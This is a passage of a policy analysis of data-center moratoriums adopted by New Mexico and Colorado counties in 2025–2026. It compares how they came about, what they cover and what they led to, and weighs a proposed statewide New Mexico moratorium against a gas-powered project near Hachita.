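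One of the Hood County projects also left the county's control when the city of Granbury annexed it. Annexation is unlikely at Hachita, which is far from any incorporated town.

Commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously approved a 180-day moratorium on new data centers, but it exempted the Stratos project, which could have up to 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to KSL's *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*. Stratos had caused most of the anger, with opponents objecting to its likely water use and to what they saw as a rushed approval. The commissioners said the project had exposed problems in the county's land-use code, which they wanted to address before anyone proposed another data center.

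Stratos was probably exempt because it already had approval, and a county takes a greater legal risk by stopping an approved project. Grant County's commissioners had no comparable reason to exempt the Hachita project, because its developer was still studying whether to build it.

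## Other moratoriums in New Mexico and Colorado, and the state's plans

Socorro, Santa Fe and Sierra counties adopted data center moratoriums in the summer of 2026, a few months before Grant County. None has run its full length, so it is too early to judge the rules they will lead to. Proposals in Socorro and Sierra counties have failed, mainly because of decisions by a university and the state land commissioner rather than the moratoriums. Two Colorado counties have already replaced their moratoriums with permanent rules, so they offer better evidence. One of them, Logan County, was dealing with Granite Renewables.

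### Project Jupiter as a warning

In September 2025, Doña Ana County's commissioners voted 4–1 to approve Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI data center, only weeks after the public learned of it. The vote was probably the biggest cause of the later moratoriums, because it gave opponents across the state an example of a county that seemed to have acted too quickly.

Paterson reports in *The Battle of Socorro (New Mexico)* that people at a May 2026 town hall in Socorro cited Project Jupiter as something to avoid. Santa Fe County listed it among the projects that had caused public concern. After Socorro County's commissioners agreed to consider a moratorium, David Mooney, a candidate for the state legislature, said it was "so nice to see a county commission actually listen". States Newsroom explained the remark as a reference to Doña Ana County.

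Some opponents traveled to support moratoriums in other counties, including speakers from Albuquerque and Isleta Pueblo who went to Santa Fe County's hearing. A full hearing room is therefore a weaker measure of local opinion than it looks, although it shows commissioners that the issue matters to many voters.

Project Jupiter may also have hurt some of the politicians who approved it. Paterson reported that Shannon Reynolds, one of the four commissioners who voted for its tax incentives, lost a three-way race for the Democratic nomination for county assessor in June 2026. Daisy Maldonado, an outspoken critic of the project, won the Democratic nomination for a commission seat. Two primaries are weak evidence of what voters thought about data centers, but commissioners elsewhere had good reason to notice.

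### Socorro County

Jason Bak of Green Data first presented the Socorro County proposal to the board of the local electric cooperative in March 2026. Green Data wanted to build the data center and a huge solar array in partnership with New Mexico Tech, a public university in Socorro. Bak said the project would take water out of the air instead of pumping groundwater. But neither Bak nor the company had ever built a data center, and two of Bak's earlier ventures, including a solar-powered cryptocurrency mine in Illinois, had failed before they got started, KANW reported.

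About 200 people attended the May town hall, where opposition was almost unanimous. By June 1, an online petition against the data center had 4,644 signatures. The county has about 16,500 people, though people living elsewhere could presumably sign too. Michael Jackson, New Mexico Tech's president, defended the talks with Green Data as a possible source of money. He said a study had found the university underfunded by $7 million and that lawmakers had not made up the shortfall.

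On June 2, Jackson announced that the project would not go ahead for the time being. The county commissioners adopted their moratorium on June 9, so it did not stop the project. The university's main explanation was that it did not own enough contiguous land. It could presumably have worked that out before March, so the opposition, and perhaps the prospect of a moratorium, may also have influenced the decision. U.S. Rep. Gabe Vasquez had urged the county to act. *Rep. Gabe Vasquez Demands Accountability from Data Center Developers* (2026), a press release from his office, credits him with "leading the fight to kill" the proposal, but it is likely to overstate his role.

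The moratorium's main effect so far is to make it harder for Green Data to return, which is useful because Jackson remained open to future proposals. However, the county may have no power over land owned by a state university, so the moratorium might not have covered the original site.

Bak welcomed the county's plan for an advisory committee, even though the moratorium had just blocked the company from private land. A few residents were more worried than Bak about the message to developers. One of them, Michael Hanover, pointed to the county's declining population and said it should be open to "responsible business".

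The committee's recommendations will be a better test of the moratorium than Green Data's departure. Socorro County's moratorium ends in June 2027, about four months before Grant County's, so Grant County's commissioners should be able to borrow from Socorro County's rules if the committee finishes on time.

### Santa Fe County

Santa Fe County commissioners voted unanimously on June 30 for an 18-month moratorium. The county had no data center proposal, but the commissioners wanted rules in place before one arrived. Acting early avoids some of the difficulties at Hachita, since no landowner loses a deal and no developer can complain that the county changed the rules to stop its project. It also makes the moratorium's effect almost impossible to measure, because nobody can count the developers who would otherwise have come.

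The original proposal covered only data centers of 100 megawatts or more. After public comment, the commissioners lowered the threshold to one megawatt, roughly the electricity use of 1,000 homes. The change matters for projects built one warehouse at a time, like Granite Renewables'. A single 75-megawatt warehouse would have fallen below the original threshold, so a developer might have tried to avoid the moratorium by presenting each warehouse as a separate project.

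The commissioners also told staff to report on their progress at least twice during the moratorium. The county plans to use the time to study groundwater, acequias (the community irrigation ditches common in northern New Mexico) and the electric grid, and to set requirements for monitoring noise and waste heat. Grant County could easily require similar progress reports, so that residents and developers would learn early if the rules were running late.

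### Sierra County and Spaceport America

After the Socorro project stalled, Green Data proposed a data center and solar array at Spaceport America, a state-owned launch site in Sierra County. Sierra County's commissioners responded on July 21 with an 18-month moratorium on data centers on private land.

The moratorium did not cover the spaceport itself, which is on state trust land. Sierra County Citizen reported that James Paxon, the commission's chairman, said the spaceport would still need the county's approval. This is doubtful because state land is usually immune from county rules.

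Commissioner Sandy Jones defended the vote partly as a message to the state. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico county adopts data center moratorium as residents protest Spaceport proposal* that the item on the agenda was a resolution to send letters of concern to state leaders. Jones argued that a moratorium "carries a bit more weight than just a letter" to officials who would soon leave office, and he expected the legislature to examine data centers closely.

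The moratorium may be legally weaker because the commissioners amended a letter into a moratorium during a meeting, without the advance notice that a county ordinance normally needs. Jones also had concerns about how it was written. If the commissioners have not since adopted it as an ordinance with proper notice, a developer on private land could probably challenge it.

Only the state could reject the Spaceport America project, and the state land commissioner did so in September. The county's vote may have influenced that decision, since the State Land Office said in July that it was reviewing the moratorium. But the project was also at an early stage, and the spaceport had not signed a lease or a development agreement with Green Data.

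Green Data's move from Socorro to Sierra County is some evidence that stopping a data center in one county can send its developer to another. The evidence is not conclusive, because one resident at the Sierra County hearing said the spaceport had been negotiating with the company since 2021.

Supporters of development also spoke at that hearing. Joan Baker, who works for a construction union, wanted to train young people from Sierra County and asked where they would work afterward. Nate Stephens, a local developer, said a moratorium "is not a strategy, it is a pause", and proposed a task force on the area's geothermal energy, brackish water and minerals. Stephens was right that a moratorium decides nothing by itself, but a county can run a task force during one, as Socorro County does with its committee.

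### Raton's postponed vote

Raton, a city of about 6,000 people, was due to vote on a moratorium on the same evening as Socorro County. Raton's commissioners postponed the decision because of an agreement they had already made.

In February 2026, officials in a small northern New Mexico city voted 3–1 for a memorandum of understanding with Atterix, a Colorado company that wanted to turn an old Kmart into a data center. Atterix was to spend six months studying whether this was feasible. Its representative, Matthew Bruff, said the project was "not a large-scale AI data center" and could use cool mountain air instead of water (Bowling, 2026, *Small northern New Mexico city postpones decision on data center moratorium*).

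The moratorium would have halted business licenses and zoning approvals for data centers, but city staff had not checked how it would affect the agreement. Mayor Pro Tem Mark Honeyfield said the city seemed to be "doing a bait-and-switch in bad faith". He also said the city had heard nothing from Atterix about the study.

A preliminary agreement to study a site delayed the vote, even though it may not have given Atterix any right to build there. Grant County's commissioners would be wise not to sign a similar agreement with Granite Renewables during their own moratorium.

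| Place | What prompted the pause | Adopted and length | Smallest data center covered | Land covered | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socorro County | Green Data's project with New Mexico Tech | June 9, 2026; one year | No known minimum | Unincorporated | The university had already halted the project |
| Santa Fe County | Projects elsewhere in the state | June 30, 2026; 18 months | 1 megawatt | Probably unincorporated only | County is developing standards |
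| Sierra County | Green Data's Spaceport America project | July 21, 2026; 18 months | No minimum | Private | The state land commissioner rejected the project |
| Grant County | The project near Hachita | October 22, 2026; one year | No known minimum | Unincorporated | Too early to tell |
| Logan County, Colorado | A review of solar rules, then Granite's project | October 21, 2025; 180 days | No known minimum | Probably unincorporated only | New rules after 119 days |

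### Logan County and Granite Renewables

Logan County's commissioners adopted their moratorium 3–0 on October 21, 2025, a week after Blake Marcus of Granite Renewables met with them. The moratorium halted permits for data centers, battery storage, wind power and community solar gardens for 180 days, according to the minutes from Logan County (2025).

Granite's project was only part of the reason for the moratorium. Mike Brownell, the commission's chairman, told Best that the county didn't know anyone was considering a data center there until it started discussing a moratorium on solar power. The commissioners already wanted to revise their solar and wind rules, and then decided to address data centers too.

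The meeting was very different from those in New Mexico. Several employees of NextEra Energy, a large power company, attended, and Andrew Fritzer of the local economic development corporation read a letter supporting data centers. Greg Brophy of The Western Way urged the commissioners to set a deadline shorter than 180 days. Commissioner Jim Santomaso said the board was "not anti-development of anything" and promised to lift each part of the moratorium as soon as the rules for it were ready. The county would start with data centers and batteries.

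The commissioners kept to this plan for data centers. The county's planning commission had recommended rules by mid-December, and Resolution 2026-5 took effect on February 17, 2026, about two months before the moratorium was due to end. *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of such measures, lists the data center part of the moratorium as replaced. Hershberger (2026) reported in *Logan County residents, commissioners debate infrastructure additions* that the county had also approved zoning rules for batteries and solar power.

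The new rules apply to data centers of one megawatt or more, and a developer needs a special use permit. Law Week Colorado's *Data centers in Colorado*, by two lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane, describes what an applicant has to provide:

- A site plan, proposed access routes, dust control measures and a road maintenance program.
- An analysis of how the project would affect county services and facilities.
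- Plans for water supply, waste disposal and erosion control.
- A wildlife plan for state and federal agencies to review. The developer cannot build in critical habitat unless the commissioners approve measures to reduce the harm.
- Notice to every property owner within a mile of the site, and to owners of mineral rights within it.
- Proof of liability insurance.

The applicant must also send its plans to the US Department of War. The likely reason is a concern, which Commissioner Jim Yahn had mentioned to Best, about building data centers near Minuteman nuclear missile silos. Law Week Colorado found the requirement surprising because the county has no active military installations.

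Most of these rules require a developer to disclose its plans, and few limit what it can build. Law Week Colorado's summary lists no cap on water use or on-site gas generation. The commissioners can still reject a project or attach conditions, and the county can ask for more information. This approach suits a county that wants a data center but does not yet know what the developer will propose, though people who object to any large gas plant would find it too weak.

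Logan County's data center rules would have helped at Hachita, where the August notice left out the water supply. But Grant County should change the requirement to notify owners within a mile, which would reach very few people around the Hurt ranch. A public meeting in Silver City, or notice over a much larger area, would work better. The rest would be easy to copy because Colorado Counties, Inc., an association of county governments, lists the rules as a model in its *Sample Regulations by County*.

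The status of Granite's Colorado project is unclear. In December 2025, Best said the company might soon formally propose it. Neither *Colorado Moratoria* nor Law Week Colorado mentions a permit application under the new rules. Granite has made more visible progress in Platte County, Wyoming, where it has won rezoning.

Granite was already looking at sites in Wyoming before Logan County's vote, and Platte County may have been a better site. The pause in Colorado was also short. The moratorium could still have sent the company to Wyoming, as Trae Miller's warning about a negative message to the market might suggest. If Granite has dropped the project, the reason could be the new rules, the price of grid power or a lack of buyers.

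Logan County is the best available evidence that a rural county can use a moratorium to write detailed rules quickly, but it had some advantages over Grant County. Its planning commission had been working on battery rules for about a year, the county already regulated wind and solar power, and NextEra offered it sample rules. Officials also had experience with large energy projects, because wind farms had added about $2.5 million a year to the county's tax base.

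### Other results in Colorado

Other Colorado governments have reached very different results. On November 10, 2026, Boulder County's commissioners unanimously replaced their moratorium with a 50-kilowatt limit on data centers, according to *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* (VandenEinde, 2026). The limit is effectively a ban for any developer like Granite, because one of the warehouses Marcus described would use 1,500 times as much power.

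Larimer County's commissioners adopted a 30-day data center moratorium in January 2026, then extended it to August. It now runs until February 2027, according to the county's *Data Center Regulations*. No developer had applied to build a data center there by late April, so the delay may have had little effect on the county. The draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts or more and divide smaller ones into three tiers, according to The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026).

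Weld County, next to Larimer, seems to have written the data center rules its commissioners approved in April 2026 without a moratorium. *Colorado Moratoria* does not list one there. The rules prohibit data centers in agricultural zones and require a developer to prove that it has water and an electricity supplier, and to keep noise at the property line within 65 decibels. Backup power counts as part of a data center only if it totals less than 50 megawatts. Rules like these would probably have kept the Hachita project off a cattle ranch, and its gas plant would have been several times too large to count as part of the data center.

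In September, Weld County approved a data center on the former site of Carestream Health, which the county had already zoned for light industry. The first phase is expected to use 27.5 megawatts, States Newsroom reported. Weld County's experience supports critics who say a county can study data centers without halting them. The example is less helpful to a county without zoning or an existing industrial site to steer developers toward.

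The Colorado cases give some support to both sides at Hachita. Critics can cite Boulder County to show that a temporary pause may become a near-total ban, and Larimer County to show that a short one may last a year. Supporters can answer that Logan County finished early. The outcomes probably depended more on what the commissioners wanted than on the moratorium itself. Logan County's commissioners wanted a data center on good terms and had a developer waiting.

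### The statewide bill

New Mexico state representatives Micaela Lara Cadena, Angelica Rubio and Eleanor Chávez and state senator Carrie Hamblen, all Democrats, announced on July 2, 2026, that they would introduce a statewide moratorium in the 2027 session. All except Chávez represent the Las Cruces area, near Project Jupiter. Rubio told a legislative committee in August that it was time to "pump the brakes" because of the way Project Jupiter had been "forced on our communities," according to Salas in *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session*.

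The bill would prohibit new large-scale data centers while the state decided how to evaluate their water use, energy demand, emissions, community benefits and effects on other customers' electricity bills, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Lawmakers To Introduce Data Center Moratorium In Upcoming Legislative Session*. The moratorium's length was still undecided in early December, according to Gentin and Bates. The session begins on January 19, and Johnson (2026) expects data centers to be part of the debate, in *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation*.

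The sponsors also want to close the "microgrid loophole" in the state's clean-energy rules. A 2026 bill, Senate Bill 235, passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House. It would essentially have held microgrids to the same renewable energy standards as other electricity providers, according to Construction Reporter's *New Mexico Lawmakers Poised to Tackle Microgrid Regulation Challenges*. Such a law could matter more for Hachita than a moratorium because it would permanently limit the project's reliance on gas.

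Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate in November's election for governor, proposed more detailed rules in September. Developers would have to build their own renewable energy sources, use closed-loop cooling, consult communities and tribes, hire New Mexico workers and post bonds to pay for cleanup. Haaland promised to sign an executive order on her first day in office pausing new large-scale projects until these protections were in place, according to Jones (2026), in *Haaland’s eight-point plan takes aim at New Mexico’s data center boom*.

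New York Governor Kathy Hochul has signed an order pausing environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centers, according to Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*. A similar order in New Mexico could stop the Hachita project's air quality permit months before any new law took effect. A developer might challenge it in court, because the governor would be halting permits that existing state law allows.

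### Objections to a statewide pause

Gregg Hull, the Republican candidate for governor, opposed a statewide moratorium and wanted officials to judge each project by local needs. His objection is reasonable because a halt that makes sense in a dry basin might not make sense near a city with spare water and an industrial park. But if each county decides for itself, developers can go to the one with the weakest rules.

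Hull also called Haaland's proposal "suspicious" because it came two days after news that Haaland's campaign had received nearly $100,000 from Oracle and Project Jupiter executives. Jones confirmed donations of $37,200 from Oracle and two of its executives. The donations are a fair reason to watch how any governor treats Project Jupiter, but not an argument against a moratorium.

Energy leaders made a stronger economic case to lawmakers in July, saying data centers could help modernize the state's outdated grid and meet its renewable energy goals (Bowling, 2026, *Data centers could modernize NM's electric grid, energy leaders say*). A large customer that pays for new power lines can leave other customers better off, especially if it owes an exit fee for closing early. One speaker discussed exit fees as a way to protect households, States Newsroom reported.

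This argument applies much less to Hachita. A data center that generates most of its power at its own gas plant has little reason to pay for the public grid, and its emissions would make the state's climate goals harder to meet. Lawmakers who accept the argument could exempt data centers that buy renewable power through a utility and still halt those with large private gas plants.

### What the bill would mean for Grant County

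A statewide moratorium could close the largest gaps in Grant County's moratorium, because the legislature can halt data centers on state land and stop state agencies from issuing them air quality permits or water rights.

The bill's effect on the Hachita project would depend on how it defines "large-scale" and "new", which lawmakers still have to decide. A failed 2026 bill in Colorado set its size threshold at 30 megawatts, which the Hachita project would easily exceed. Smaller data centers would remain the county's responsibility. If the bill exempted projects that already had a state permit, Granite Renewables would have a good reason to get one quickly.

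New Mexico laws normally take effect 90 days after a session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to make them effective immediately. A bill passed in March without that vote would take effect in mid-June, about four months before the county's pause is likely to end. If the state's moratorium lasted a year or more, Granite Renewables could not build at Hachita until at least mid-2028, even if Grant County had finished its rules and was ready to approve the project.

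The commissioners should not count on the bill passing. In 2026, Colorado's legislature considered one bill to attract data centers with tax breaks and another to regulate them strictly, and passed neither. If Grant County spent the spring waiting for New Mexico's legislature and the bill failed, the county would have only about seven months left to write its own rules.

If the bill passes, the county's work could still be useful, depending on whether the state's rules set a minimum or replace local ones. Under Haaland's plan, counties could adopt stricter rules or ban data centers. A single statewide standard could instead prevent Grant County from adding its own limits on lighting, dust or water. The county therefore has a strong interest in asking its legislators to protect local rules, whatever it decides about the data center near Hachita.
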